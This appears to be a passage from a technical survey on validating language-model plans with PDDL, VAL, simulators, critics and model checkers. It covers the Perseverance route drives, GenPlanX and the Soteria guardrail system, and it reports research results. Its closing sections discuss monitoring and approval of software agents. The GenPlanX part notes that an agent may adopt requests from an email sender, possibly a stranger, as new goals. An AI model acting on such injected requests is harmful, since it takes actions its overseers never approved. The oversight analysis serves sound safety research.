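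- The files parse. A parser checks the syntax, and many also check that each predicate has the right number and types of arguments.
- The problem is solvable. A planner finds a plan, and VAL can confirm that it is valid for the generated files.
- The plans work in the intended problem. VAL checks a plan from the generated files against a reference, a set of files that people have written and consider correct. VAL can also check plans from the reference against the generated files.
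- The problem is equivalent to the intended one. A program compares the two descriptions themselves instead of a sample of plans.

Checking each domain's plan in the other domain shows whether the generated domain is too permissive or too restrictive. With the faulty pick-up action, the four-step plan from the correct domain works in the generated domain, but the generated domain's two-step plan fails in the correct one, so the generated domain is too permissive. It would be too restrictive if its own plan worked in the correct domain but the correct domain's plan failed in the generated one.

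Plans can pass this test even when the generated problem differs from the intended one. Suppose the model writes the goal "on a b and on-table c" instead of "on a b". The usual four-step plan is valid for both, but a plan that ends by putting c back on top of a satisfies only the original goal. In this case the difference is harmless to a user who wants one plan, because any plan for the generated problem also works for the intended one. It would matter if the planner had to find an optimal plan or decide whether the problem was solvable.

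### How Planetarium tests equivalence

*Planetarium* (2024) is a benchmark of 145,918 English descriptions of planning problems, each paired with a correct problem file. The model receives a description and writes a problem file. Comparing the model's file with the correct one as text would reject many correct answers, because facts can appear in any order, objects can have different names, and two goals can mean the same thing without listing the same facts.

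The benchmark therefore turns each problem into a graph, a network that links facts to the objects they mention. Before comparing two graphs, it completes the goals by adding facts that must be true whenever the stated ones are. For example, if there are only three blocks and the goal is a on b and b on c, then c must be on the table, a must be clear and the hand must be empty. Listing these facts doesn't change what the goal requires. The benchmark then checks for a one-to-one matching between the two graphs that preserves every link.

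Someone has to write separate rules for completing goals in each domain. *Planetarium* covers only Blocksworld, Gripper and Floor Tile, and supports only the simplest form of PDDL.

Of the problem files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference. For about seven descriptions in ten, a planner would have solved a different problem from the one described. These figures don't measure whether the plans would also have worked in the intended problem, so some of the wrong files may still have led to usable plans.

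Weaker models can fail earlier, by writing files that don't parse or that the planner can't solve. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, 76.3% of the files from Llama 3.1 8B parsed, and the planner solved only 9.7% of those. After fine-tuning on correct examples, 85.7% parsed and the planner solved 80.1% of those. The researchers also had the model repair its file repeatedly until the planner found a plan. Such a loop can correct errors that remove plans, but it stops when an error only adds them, because the planner then finds a plan.

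### Acceptance by tools and agreement with a reference

GPT-4o's result is now out of date. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on about 60 problems from each of several sets. For each problem, the models received an English description and a correct domain file, and wrote the problem file.

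The system accepted a file if it parsed, followed the domain's rules for predicates, led to a plan that VAL accepted, and matched the description according to a language model. Otherwise, the model received feedback and could repair the file up to twice. The researchers compared the files with a reference only afterwards, since a real user would not have one.

The study used the equivalence check from *Planetarium* where possible. For the other domains, it required the objects, initial facts, goal facts and quantity to minimise to match the reference exactly, except for the objects' names. Each cell of the table gives the share of files the system accepted, followed by the share that agreed with the reference. The prompts included one solved example.

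| Problems | Comparison | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | Equivalence | 58.3% / 41.7% | 98.3% / 98.3% | 100% / 100% |
| AutoPlanBench, same three domains | Equivalence | 75.0% / 71.4% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| AutoPlanBench, three other domains | Exact match | 48.3% / 65.0% | 100% / 98.3% | 100% / 66.7% |
| Six domains with numbers or durations | Exact match | 73.3% / 6.7% | 96.7% / 13.3% | 100% / 21.7% |

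Without the example, GPT-5.5 still wrote equivalent files for 93.2% of the Planetarium problems, and Opus 4.7 did so for all of them. The two models have nearly solved this part of the task, at least for small problems in familiar domains. But the benchmark has been public since 2024, so the models may have seen some of its problems in training.

The low figures in the last row are harder to interpret, because a file can fail the exact match and still be correct. When Opus 4.7 worked on the Planetarium problems without an example, all 60 of its files were equivalent to the reference, but only 46 matched it exactly. The gap in the last row is much wider, however, and some of the mismatches are real errors. In one problem about a planetary rover, GPT-4.1-mini left out the description's requirement to use as few battery recharges as possible, so a planner could return a valid plan with unnecessary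 recharges.

An exact match can also be too lenient. A file that swaps the names of blocks a and c throughout still counts as a match, but a robot with labelled blocks would move the wrong ones.

For GPT-4.1-mini, the system sometimes rejected correct files. In the three other AutoPlanBench domains, 11 of the 60 files matched the reference but were rejected. Repairs reduced the number of files that matched the reference, from 40 to 34 without an example and from 43 to 39 with one. A model may change a correct file when the system wrongly reports a problem with it.

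### New domains

The problems that Rosa and colleagues used came with correct domain files. Writing the domain file is harder, and well-known domains are a poor test of it because models may remember them from training. Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues therefore wrote 24 new domains by hand for *ALPSBench*, split evenly between easy, medium and hard. They gave nine models the types and predicates of each domain and had them write the actions. Some prompts contained only each action's name and parameters, while others added a short description.

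Most models could write PDDL that parsed. With up to three attempts to correct syntax errors, all of the PDDL from GPT-5-mini and o4-mini parsed in several settings. To test whether the PDDL also had the right meaning, Tantakoun and colleagues took two problems in each of the 16 easy and medium domains and generated up to 100 plans per problem, using both the model's domain and the correct one. A model's domain passed only if VAL accepted all of its plans under the correct domain and all of the correct domain's plans under the model's. GPT-5-mini did best, passing five of the 16. One rejected plan among hundreds was enough to fail a domain, so some of the other 11 may have been nearly right.

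The hard domains use conditional effects and rules about all objects of a type, which the planner for this test did not support. The researchers instead compared one plan in each direction for 32 problems. GPT-OSS 120B did best, with plans that worked in both directions for 11 of the 32. Across all models, the most common discrepancy was a domain that was too permissive, as in the Blocksworld example.

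When a prompt gives only an action's name, the model has to guess the preconditions, and more than one set may be reasonable. Hu and colleagues tested the effect of spelling out the preconditions and effects in the description. They scored each action's preconditions with F1, which combines the share of the model's preconditions that were correct with the share of the correct ones that it included. Scores measured after up to three syntax corrections rose from 44.0 to 65.0 out of 100 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 56.4 to 65.1 for GPT-4o.

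With the less detailed descriptions, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the 16 models in that study, with 65.0 for preconditions and 67.3 for effects. Files that did not parse appear to have counted as zero, and without them the averages would be about 73 and 76.

The results for familiar and new domains therefore differ for several reasons. ALPSBench required models to write whole actions instead of a problem file, often gave them little information, and tested smaller or older models. Neither ALPSBench nor the study by Rosa and colleagues shows how well the strongest models of 2026 write new domains.

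### A language model as critic of faithfulness

One way to catch the many errors that parsers and planners miss is to have a language model compare the PDDL with the description. In a preliminary experiment by Hu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote domain files, and people and a language model separately checked them for errors in meaning. The model's judgments were correct 55.0% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.10.

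The model found 45.0% of the faulty domains, and 56.2% of the domains it called faulty were faulty. These figures would fit a test with 20 faulty and 20 correct domains in which it flagged nine faulty and seven correct ones, which is little better than chance. The study does not name the model, and newer models may do better.

Tantakoun and colleagues gave their nine models an easier version of the task. They took an action from a new domain and either left it unchanged or introduced one error, keeping the rest of the domain correct. They then asked yes-or-no questions about a particular kind of error. The models answered correctly 83.0% of the time for an added predicate and 70.5% for a missing one. When the models also had to name the predicate, the scores fell to 54.9% and 44.5%.

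Across all the yes-or-no questions, the models missed 50 of 432 errors and wrongly flagged 189 of 648 correct actions. On 40 open questions, where a model had to decide whether there was an error, what kind it was and which predicate was responsible, o4-mini answered 30 correctly. This is much better than chance, but a real domain can have several errors at once, with no guarantee that the other actions are right.

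Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on problem files by hand, and 13 were right. The model accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones. In one of the rejected files, a crate was clear and stood on another crate. The model marked this as a contradiction, although "clear" only means that nothing is on top of the crate. The sample was small and the researchers selected it to cover different kinds of cases, so it does not give a reliable error rate.

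A critic may do better if it reads the finished plans instead of the PDDL files, as the PlanAgent in PDDLCoder did with some success. A missing precondition is hard to see in a domain file but easy to see in a plan where, for example, the robot hand picks up a block that has another on top of it. No experiment described here compares the two approaches directly.

### Human review, test plans and simulators

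A person can review the domain file once for all problems in the domain, using English translations like those in Guan and colleagues' study. This review is not easy, since Tantakoun and colleagues report that even people writing the medium domains had to revise them extensively. Missing preconditions may also be harder for reviewers to notice than wrong ones, as they were for the models.

Test plans make the review more systematic if they include some that VAL should reject. In the Blocksworld example, VAL should accept the four-step plan and reject the two-step one. If the file contains the faulty pick-up action, VAL accepts both plans.

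Blocksworld has only nine preconditions, so nine short plans that each break exactly one of them would show whether any single precondition is missing from the domain file. For instance, picking up b and then unstacking c from a breaks only the rule that the hand must be empty. But someone who can write all nine plans already knows the rules and could check the file directly.

A planner can save some of this work. It solves a few small problems with the generated domain, and a person checks the plans for steps that should be impossible. Short plans are especially useful because a missing rule often allows a shortcut. Whenever the reviewer finds such a shortcut, the plan becomes a test for later versions of the domain file. A file can still pass every test and be wrong in a case nobody thought of.

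A simulator can run each plan without anyone reading it, as in PDDLCoder's final test. This requires a simulator, which is itself a description of the task that someone has to get right. The simulator also tests only the plans it runs. Some systems instead build the domain model by exploring an unknown environment, where a wrong action may do real damage.

### Whether this only moves the problem

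One objection to this approach is that, instead of checking whether a plan is right, someone now has to check whether the PDDL describes the task correctly, which may be just as hard.

The main reply is that one domain model can be reused for many plans. The Blocksworld domain contains nine preconditions and 18 effects, and a person can read all 27 in a few minutes. Each 1,000-step plan requires at least 2,000 precondition checks. Once the domain file is right, VAL can run these checks for any number of plans.

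Correcting the domain description also protects later plans, which correcting a single plan does not. If someone adds the missing precondition "clear ?x" to pick-up, VAL will reject any later plan that picks up an object with something on top of it. Until someone finds the omission, though, it can cause errors in every plan that depends on the missing rule.

The reply works less well for the problem file, which is new for each task. Rosa and colleagues found many of their errors in the initial state. In a warehouse, a program could take the initial state from the stock database, so the language model would write only the goal. A person can check a goal such as "on a b" at a glance, even when the plan is very long.

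Reusing a domain file also does not help when a task comes up only once, or when the rules change so often that each plan needs a new review. If the plan has only a few steps, reading it may take less effort than reading the domain file.

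## Checking plans where no complete formal model exists

Reviewing a domain file requires knowing the rules of the task, and often nobody knows all of them. A household robot can't see what is inside a closed cupboard, and nobody has written down all the ways sand can affect a rover's wheels. VAL needs complete files, so it can't fully check plans for such tasks.

### Where the assumptions fail

Joo (2014) lists eight assumptions of classical planning in lecture slides. Real tasks often break these assumptions in one of five ways. In some cases, an extended planning language makes part of the check possible again.

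Classical planning assumes a fully known initial state. Suppose a robot can't see whether block c is on block a. It could use a contingent plan, which branches depending on what the robot observes. The robot looks at a, then follows the four-step plan if c is there or the two-step plan if a is clear. A program can check both branches if someone has listed every possible initial state, but ten unknown yes-or-no facts can produce 1,024 of them.

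**Uncertain effects.** Each action should have exactly one outcome. If the gripper drops one block in ten as it lifts, the four-step plan lifts two blocks and so works with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Probabilistic PDDL (PPDDL) can express this, and a program can calculate the probability, but someone then has to decide whether 81% is good enough. Fern's *Classical STRIPS Planning* describes the standard model for such problems, in which the aim is to maximise expected reward instead of meeting a goal condition.

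Checking a plan formally assumes that only the planner's own actions change the world, but someone may put a cup on block a after the robot has looked at it. The modeller can include what other people might do as possible outcomes of the robot's actions, and a program can then check the plan against each one. This covers only the behaviour the modeller thought of. If the model allows people to do anything at all, hardly any plan passes.

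**Continuous quantities.** Simple PDDL has only true and false facts, and its actions take no time. Numeric and temporal PDDL add numbers and durations, so a validator can fully check plans that involve them, as with the lander's battery, if the equations are right. The equations for wheels on sand may be wrong. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026), a paper on the Perseverance rover, points out that the rover's navigation system finds geometrically safe paths, but that geometry alone doesn't capture slipping.

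Some goals are hard to define formally. In classical planning, a goal is a set of facts. PDDL3 can also express preferences, but only ones that someone can state in terms of facts. Kambhampati and colleagues see little possibility of a verifier for a task like writing a good essay, and extending PDDL would not change that.

The extended languages also require more information than simple PDDL does. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* that planners for hidden facts and uncertain effects need complete models written by hand. Someone who doesn't know what a cupboard contains is also unlikely to know the exact probability of each possibility.

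### Writing the model while acting

An agent can instead start with an incomplete model and correct it as it goes. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (Gong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PDDLego+, which does this in two text-based simulators. In CoinCollector, the agent looks for a coin in up to 11 rooms and sees only the room it is in. In ALFWorld, it does household tasks, such as putting a hot slice of tomato on a countertop.

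The language model receives the names and parameters of the actions, but not their preconditions or effects. PDDLego+ then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes both PDDL files from what it has observed, with a goal it can reach now, such as entering an unvisited room.
2. Fast Downward searches for a plan. If it fails, the model receives the error and revises the files, up to five times.
3. The simulator carries out the plan. If it rejects an action, it returns to the state before the plan, and the model revises the files using the error message, again up to five times.
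4. If every action works, the model adds its new observations to the files and sets the next goal.

Each plan therefore tests the files, because the files imply that every action in the plan will be possible. In one run, o3-mini's first domain file let the agent move only through open doors. This worked in the kitchen, where the agent opened a door and walked into the backyard. The model then wrote that a closed door led from the backyard to the driveway, but the simulator reported that there was no door to open. The model added a predicate for rooms connected without a door, and the agent then found the coin.

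The table shows how many of 100 tasks each method solved. In direct planning, the language model chooses one action at a time and can try again after an error. PDDLego is an earlier system that doesn't revise its files after errors.

| Model | Task | Direct planning | PDDLego | PDDLego+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | CoinCollector | 52 | 49 | 86 |
| GPT-4.1 | CoinCollector | 94 | 12 | 48 |
| DeepSeek R1 | CoinCollector | 55 | 5 | 41 |
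| o3-mini | ALFWorld | 5 | 3 | 38 |
| GPT-4.1 | ALFWorld | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | ALFWorld | 17 | 4 | 19 |

Revising the files helped every model, but only o3-mini clearly did better with PDDLego+ than by planning directly. GPT-4.1 solved nearly twice as many CoinCollector tasks when it chose the actions itself. The two-point differences in ALFWorld could be due to chance.

PDDLego+ also had help that might not be available in a real environment. The simulators' replies were often as vague as "Nothing happens", so Gong and colleagues wrote more informative ones by hand. A message like "You can't slice without a knife" nearly spells out the missing precondition. The prompts also included a goal template and other guidance. With a simpler prompt, o3-mini's ALFWorld score fell from 38 to 7.

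### Faults that a successful run doesn't expose

Gong and colleagues took ten domain files from successful CoinCollector runs and reused them unchanged in new runs. Only three were complete. Five omitted a location from the action for opening doors, and two omitted a condition about closed doors from the action for moving. The complete files led to success in 20 of 30 runs (67%), and the incomplete ones in 28 of 70 (40%).

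All ten files had previously led an agent to the coin. A fault shows up only when a plan depends on the faulty part. For example, a domain file that wrongly lets the agent walk through closed doors still works if every door on the agent's route is open. A successful run is therefore evidence only about the rules the plan relied on, in the situations where they applied.

The researchers also examined 27 errors that o3-mini had failed to resolve in ALFWorld. About a third were problems with syntax or types, and another third were wrong preconditions or effects, such as letting the agent put down an object it wasn't holding. The rest were in the problem file, where the model added a wine bottle it had never observed, set the goal of finding an object the agent already held, or dropped a room it had visited. Some runs ended after the agent had repeatedly rediscovered the same area.

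### Learning without error messages: PSALM-V

*PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) works without explicit error messages. It uses images, and when an action fails, it may observe only that nothing has changed. A language model then guesses the reason and proposes new preconditions and effects. The system still receives the names of the actions and predicates.

Because a guess may be wrong, PSALM-V gives each proposed condition a weight between 0 and 1, which is the probability of including it in the next domain file. The weight starts at 1 and changes whenever the language model proposes a new set of conditions:

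new weight = 0.8 × old weight + 0.2 (if proposed again) − 0.14 (if the opposite is proposed)

A condition that the model stops proposing falls from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.64, so it can survive one bad guess. (The published formula takes the smaller of this result and zero, which would remove every condition. It presumably should take the larger.)

PSALM-V completed 74% of the tasks in ALFRED, a 3D household simulator. RoboGPT, the best earlier system, completed 60%, and Claude 3.7 completed 37% by planning directly. When Claude or GPT-4o wrote the domain file in a single attempt, no task succeeded. PSALM-V needed 24 resets and 158 actions to learn the domain. Without the guessed error messages, it needed 37 resets and 241 actions, and its domain files were much less accurate. PSALM-V always won in two simpler games, but so did GPT-4o without any PDDL.

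Zhu and colleagues also tested the system on a real robot arm with three Blocksworld tasks. It learned every precondition and effect correctly after an average of 9.3 actions, without resets. Even so, it met all the goal conditions in only one task and half of them in the other two. A correct domain file doesn't prevent errors in execution, and the arm sometimes mishandled blocks, for instance by putting the blue one on the orange one.

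### How much to assume about unseen facts

An agent that can't see everything also has to decide how far ahead to plan. In their study of planning commitment, Huang and colleagues compared a conservative agent, which relies only on facts it has been given or has observed, with an aggressive agent, which fills in missing facts with guesses and plans all the way to the goal.

The experiments used 100 Coin Collector problems with nine rooms. The agent was told which room held the coin but not how the rooms were connected. Some aggressive agents also received statistics, such as room 3 being directly west of room 8 in 83% of cases. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Flash. A failed attempt is one that ends in a rejected action.

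| Method | Solved | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the plan, conservative | 100% | 0.09 | 4.43 |
| Writes the plan, aggressive | 99% | 2.69 | 3.68 |
| Writes the plan, aggressive with statistics | 100% | 1.51 | 2.51 |
| Writes PDDL, conservative | 100% | 0.29 | 4.91 |
| Writes PDDL, aggressive | 100% | 2.89 | 3.90 |
| Writes PDDL, aggressive with statistics | 99% | 2.11 | 3.11 |

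When Gemini wrote the plan without statistics, guessing saved less than one call per problem and caused 2.6 more failures. With statistics, guessing saved about two calls and caused 1.4 more failures. Whether the saved calls justify the extra failures depends on how serious a failed action is.

The models treated the statistics almost as facts. The format of a classical problem file encourages this, because a connection is either in the file or not, with no way to give it a probability such as 83%. Gemini even restated some likely connections after observations showed that they didn't exist. The statistics were perfectly accurate because they came from the test problems. The study didn't test inaccurate statistics, which could lead to much worse results.

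A conservative strategy also doesn't help if the model doesn't keep accurate track of its observations. DeepSeek-Flash failed 1.59 times per Coin Collector problem when it wrote PDDL conservatively, nearly always because it left the agent's old location in the problem file. In ALFWorld it failed 11.58 times per problem with conservative PDDL and 10.65 times with aggressive PDDL.

Huang and colleagues recommend conservative planning where failures are costly or irreversible, as in automating a laboratory procedure. They haven't tested this advice in a real setting.

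### Simulators, partial critics and learned predictors

When no one can write a complete model for VAL, other programs can still check a plan, but their acceptance proves less.

A simulator carries out the plan in an imitation of the environment. Acceptance proves that the plan worked in this simulator, from this starting state. If the simulator includes chance, one can run the plan many times. When all n independent runs succeed, one can be 95% confident that the plan's failure rate in the simulator is below

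1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 3% for 100 runs and 0.3% for 1,000. More runs don't help with a mistake in the simulator itself. If it models sand as firm ground, all 1,000 runs will contain the same error.

A plan that passes a critic for a single constraint, such as the budget check in travel planning, satisfies that constraint according to the critic's data. A partial domain file can serve as such a critic. If VAL accepts the plan, the plan breaks none of the rules in the file and reaches the goal as the file describes it. If VAL rejects the plan, it may still be fine, because the file may lack a fact or an effect that would make the failed precondition true.

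A learned predictor estimates outcomes from past experience. *Learning to Drive on Mars* presents one that estimates how easily a rover can cross a stretch of ground. Its training data come from about 500 Martian days and 45 kilometres of Perseverance's driving, and include measurements of tilt and slip. The researchers then tested the system on a similar rover on Earth. Such a predictor can learn about slip without an equation for it. A favourable prediction is evidence that a particular route will work, but not proof, and the evidence is weaker on ground unlike the training data.

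Language models can also learn to judge plans in this way, and Kambhampati and colleagues allow this when soundness doesn't have to be guaranteed. But each extra attempt gives the model another chance to accept a bad plan, as in GPT-4's self-critique loop.

### When critics can only raise no objection

Kambhampati and colleagues compare their LLM-Modulo framework to NASA mission planning, where people and programs each examine a proposed plan from their own perspective. Each can at most issue a "no objection" certificate. For example, a power specialist might confirm that the battery will stay above its minimum charge without judging whether the wheels will grip.

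They use the comparison to argue for critics over conventional planners, and a plan that several critics have examined is safer than one that nobody has checked. But here the framework lacks the guarantee it has in Blocksworld, because no one can show that a mission's critics together cover everything that could go wrong.

Adding critics helps most when they miss different faulty plans. If two critics each miss 10% of faulty plans and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of faulty plans get past both. If both rely on the same inaccurate map, they may miss the same plans, and as many as 10% can get past both.

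### Perseverance's drives in December 2025

The Perseverance Mars mission used this kind of checking on routes planned by Anthropic's Claude models. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover drove 210 metres along these routes on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) led the work.

Claude analysed orbital images and terrain slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints, where the rover takes up new instructions. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which was developed for Mars rovers.

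JPL's engineers then ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked over 500,000 variables. NASA says they did this to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

According to NASA's summary, the AI created the route without input from human route planners. People reviewed it afterwards, and Anthropic reports that they made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level images showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the drivers divided the route more finely than Claude had. Claude hadn't seen those images, although NASA says it used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on.

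The two drives show that a language model's route can pass these checks and work on Mars. They provide little evidence of how reliable such routes are, because there were only two, and neither NASA nor Anthropic reports how many drafts failed or how human planners would have done on the same ground. According to Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time it takes to plan a route.

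The change at the corridor illustrates why a partial check isn't enough, because it came from people who had information the model lacked. Perseverance can also steer around obstacles between waypoints on its own, so the route didn't have to avoid every rock.

### Comparing each result with the prediction

Classical planning assumes that the planner gets no feedback during execution. Execution monitoring drops this assumption. After each action, the agent compares the state the model predicted with the state it observes, and if they differ, it stops or makes a new plan.

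In the Blocksworld example, the model predicts that after "unstack c a" the hand will be holding block c and block a will be clear. If a camera shows c still on a, the agent can write the observed state into a new problem file and plan again from there.

Some differences don't affect the rest of the plan. Once c is on the table, the remaining steps are to pick up a and stack it on b. These steps require only that a is clear and on the table, b is clear, and the hand is empty. The agent can therefore carry on if someone has moved c to a shelf, but it needs a new plan if someone has put c on b, because b is no longer clear.

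Zhu and colleagues used a simple monitor in their robot experiment. After each action, the system compared before-and-after images with the action's description and stopped if they didn't match.

Waiting for an action to fail is a weaker form of monitoring. In the Coin Collector experiments by Huang and colleagues, moves depended only on direction, so an agent with a wrong map could enter a different room from the one in its plan. This happened in 809 of the 3,953 rounds of aggressive planning, and in 805 of those 809 the agent kept following the plan until a later action failed. Comparing the room it had entered with the room in the plan would have revealed the mistake at once.

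A monitor detects a mistake only after the action has had its effect. That is usually good enough in Coin Collector, where an agent in the wrong room can walk back, but it is too late if a robot has dropped a glass or a program has sent money to the wrong account. In 2009 the Mars rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out. Monitoring a rover from Earth adds further delay, because a signal can take about 20 minutes to travel between the planets.

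If a plan contains 20 irreversible actions, each with an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the probability of at least one mistake is about 18%. Monitoring can stop the agent after the first mistake and may prevent further damage, but it doesn't reduce the probability of that first mistake. The problem would be worse for PDDLego+ and PSALM-V outside a simulator, because they learn many of their rules from actions that fail.

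An agent can lower the risk by observing the preconditions again immediately before an irreversible action. This catches facts that have changed or that the agent misread earlier, but not preconditions missing from the domain file, because the agent checks only those the file lists.

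## Validated plans for software agents and the people who oversee them

Software agents also take actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or paying a refund. A company can have an employee approve the plan before the agent starts. If a validator has accepted the plan, the employee doesn't have to work out whether each step is possible or whether the steps together reach the goal. But the validator's verdict depends on several things the employee may be unable to check.

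### What the approver has to trust

Suppose a customer asks an airline's software agent to cancel a reservation, but the airline doesn't allow cancellations once the customer has taken one of the flights. A validated plan is safe to approve only if everything in the table is correct.

| What has to be right | Example of an error | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | It accepts a plan with an impossible step | Specialists, once for all users |
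| Domain model | It allows cancellation after a flight | Someone who knows the airline's rules |
| Goal | It names the wrong reservation | The customer or the employee |
| Agent's adherence to the plan | It skips a check that the plan includes | A monitoring program, or a person reading the log afterwards |

A non-expert can most easily check the goal, by comparing "reservation RES123 is cancelled" with the customer's message. The employee can also read the plan's steps in English, preferably translated with fixed templates, since a language model might mistranslate a wrong step as a sensible one. Reviewing the domain model requires knowledge of the rules, and even experts can overlook a missing precondition. The employee has to trust the validator, and approves the plan before anyone can know whether the agent will follow it.

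### Office tasks

*GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (Borrajo, Canonaco and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from JPMorgan Chase that reads data files, makes charts and sends emails. People write the domain file. For each request, a language model lists the objects, initial facts and goals in JSON, a structured data format. A compiler turns the list into PDDL, and Fast Downward finds a plan.

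The researchers chose JSON because language models write it more easily than PDDL and because objects in PDDL are only symbols. An agent needs a path to open a file and an address to send an email. In JSON, each object can include such a value. The planner uses only the symbol, and the program that carries out the action looks up the value.

The planner therefore never checks the values. In one example, a user asks how many appointments are "at an hour between 8 and 11". The model writes a filter for hours from 8 to 11 inclusive, which would presumably count an appointment at 11:45. The PDDL problem refers to this filter only as "query2", so the plan would be valid with any other filter. An approver who saw only the PDDL plan could not tell which hours the filter covers.

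The formal problem can also differ from the request without affecting the plan. In another example, the request sets the cost of reading a database at 3, but the published problem file sets it at 2. The plan has the lowest cost with either value.

After each action, GenPlanX checks whether it succeeded and makes a new plan if it didn't. These checks can be shallow. After reading a data file, the system only confirms that the result is a table, so it would accept a table from the wrong file. When the agent reads an email, it may also adopt the sender's requests as goals and plan for them. An employee who approved the original plan has not approved these new goals, and a stranger could have sent the email.

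Borrajo and colleagues give worked examples but don't report an overall success rate. They had two language models plan one of the tasks directly, five times each. GPT-4o wrote four correct plans, none of them optimal, and o3-mini wrote three, two of them optimal. With hints such as "You are missing the query step", both models found the optimal plan every time, but the hints came from people who knew the answer.

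In *Scaling LLM Planning*, Kang (2025) tested models on many more problems. His program, NL2Flow, generated 2,296 small workflow problems in which each action needs certain inputs and produces certain outputs. For example, a visa application might need a passport number, which the agent can get from a travel database after asking for the user's name.

Kang could not use VAL because it lacked PDDL features that NL2Flow needs, so he used a planner as the checker. The planner looks for the shortest solution to the original problem that includes every action in the model's plan. If that solution is longer than the model's plan, the model left something out and its plan is invalid.

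On the solvable problems, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote a valid plan for 85% (86% in the paper's abstract) and a shortest possible plan for 69%. No shortest plan had more than eight steps. All the models had difficulty recognising unsolvable problems.

DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B made no mistakes when they only had to translate the problem into JSON for a planner. This supports GenPlanX's design, but a program wrote the English descriptions and spelled out every input and output, which an office worker's request wouldn't do. DeepSeek Coder reliably produced well-formed JSON, but its translations had, on average, more than six invented elements and more than six missing ones.

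### Model checking

A model checker is a program that tests whether a property holds in every possible run of a system. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) used one to check plans written in English. A language model translated a problem and a plan from PlanBench into a formal model, in which each action changes the state if its preconditions hold. It also wrote a formula stating that the goal eventually becomes true. The model checker NuSMV then checked whether the formula held.

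For comparison, the language models also judged the plans directly. The error rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall, and exclude plans whose formal model NuSMV could not read.

| Method | Invalid plans accepted | Valid plans rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o translates, NuSMV checks | 40% | 54% | 35% |
| GPT-4o judges directly | 3% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5 translates, NuSMV checks | 0.7% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
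| GPT-5 judges directly | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0% |

Both models did better without the model checker, NuSMV. It applies the rules exactly, but the translations it was given contained mistakes. Some of GPT-5's translations also passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do.

An approver should therefore not assume that a formal verdict is more reliable than a language model's opinion if the same model wrote the formal description. But someone can inspect and correct the formal description. PlanBench problems also have PDDL files, so VAL could have checked these plans without anyone translating the rules.

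GPT-5 judged plans far more accurately than GPT-4 had in the self-critique experiments, though it was not judging its own plans.

### Checking plans against a company's rules: Soteria

In *Soteria*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) instead had people check the formal rules before any agent used them.

1. A language model turns the airline's written policy and the descriptions of its software tools into logical rules. People compare these with the policy clause by clause and add what is missing.
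2. For each request, a language model writes a plan as a short program with branches. A plan for a cancellation might look up the reservation, calculate how long ago the customer booked, and cancel if it was at most 24 hours ago.
3. Dafny, a program that proves properties of other programs, checks that the plan gives each tool acceptable inputs, cannot get stuck, and follows the rules on every branch. It rejects this plan because nothing in it checks whether the customer has already flown. The planner sees the error and has up to eight retries.
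4. The agent carries out the plan. Before each step, a monitor checks the proposed action against the rules and the record of earlier actions, and blocks it if it would break a rule. The agent can then look in the plan for another way to continue.

If no plan passes in full, the agent uses the best partly verified one and the monitor enforces the remaining rules.

The rules can also cover where information comes from. One requires the refund amount to depend on data from the reservation, which prevents the agent from inventing a figure. The rule doesn't check the arithmetic, so a plan that refunded twice the fare would satisfy it, though another rule might forbid that plan.

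He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark that includes work with files and documents. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four.

| Tasks | Completed without guardrails | Completed without guardrails or violations | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
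| Shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

With Soteria, no model broke a formal rule on any task. All four alternatives that He and colleagues tested had some violations, and the best of them had violations on 7% of the tasks in one set.

The monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations, so the count of zero doesn't show how often an agent broke a part of the written policy that the rules failed to capture. The main results also leave out false alarms, in which the monitor blocks an action that the policy allows.

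The researchers conclude that agents can be made safer without becoming less useful. That holds for the airline and the shop, but on Toolathlon, Claude completed 13 of the 43 tasks without guardrails and only eight with Soteria. Some of the completions lost with Soteria may have been harmless. For example, one Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, but an agent that skips this step may still have written the file correctly.

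Soteria also makes a new plan each time the customer replies. With Claude, this raised the cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### Whether the agent follows the approved plan

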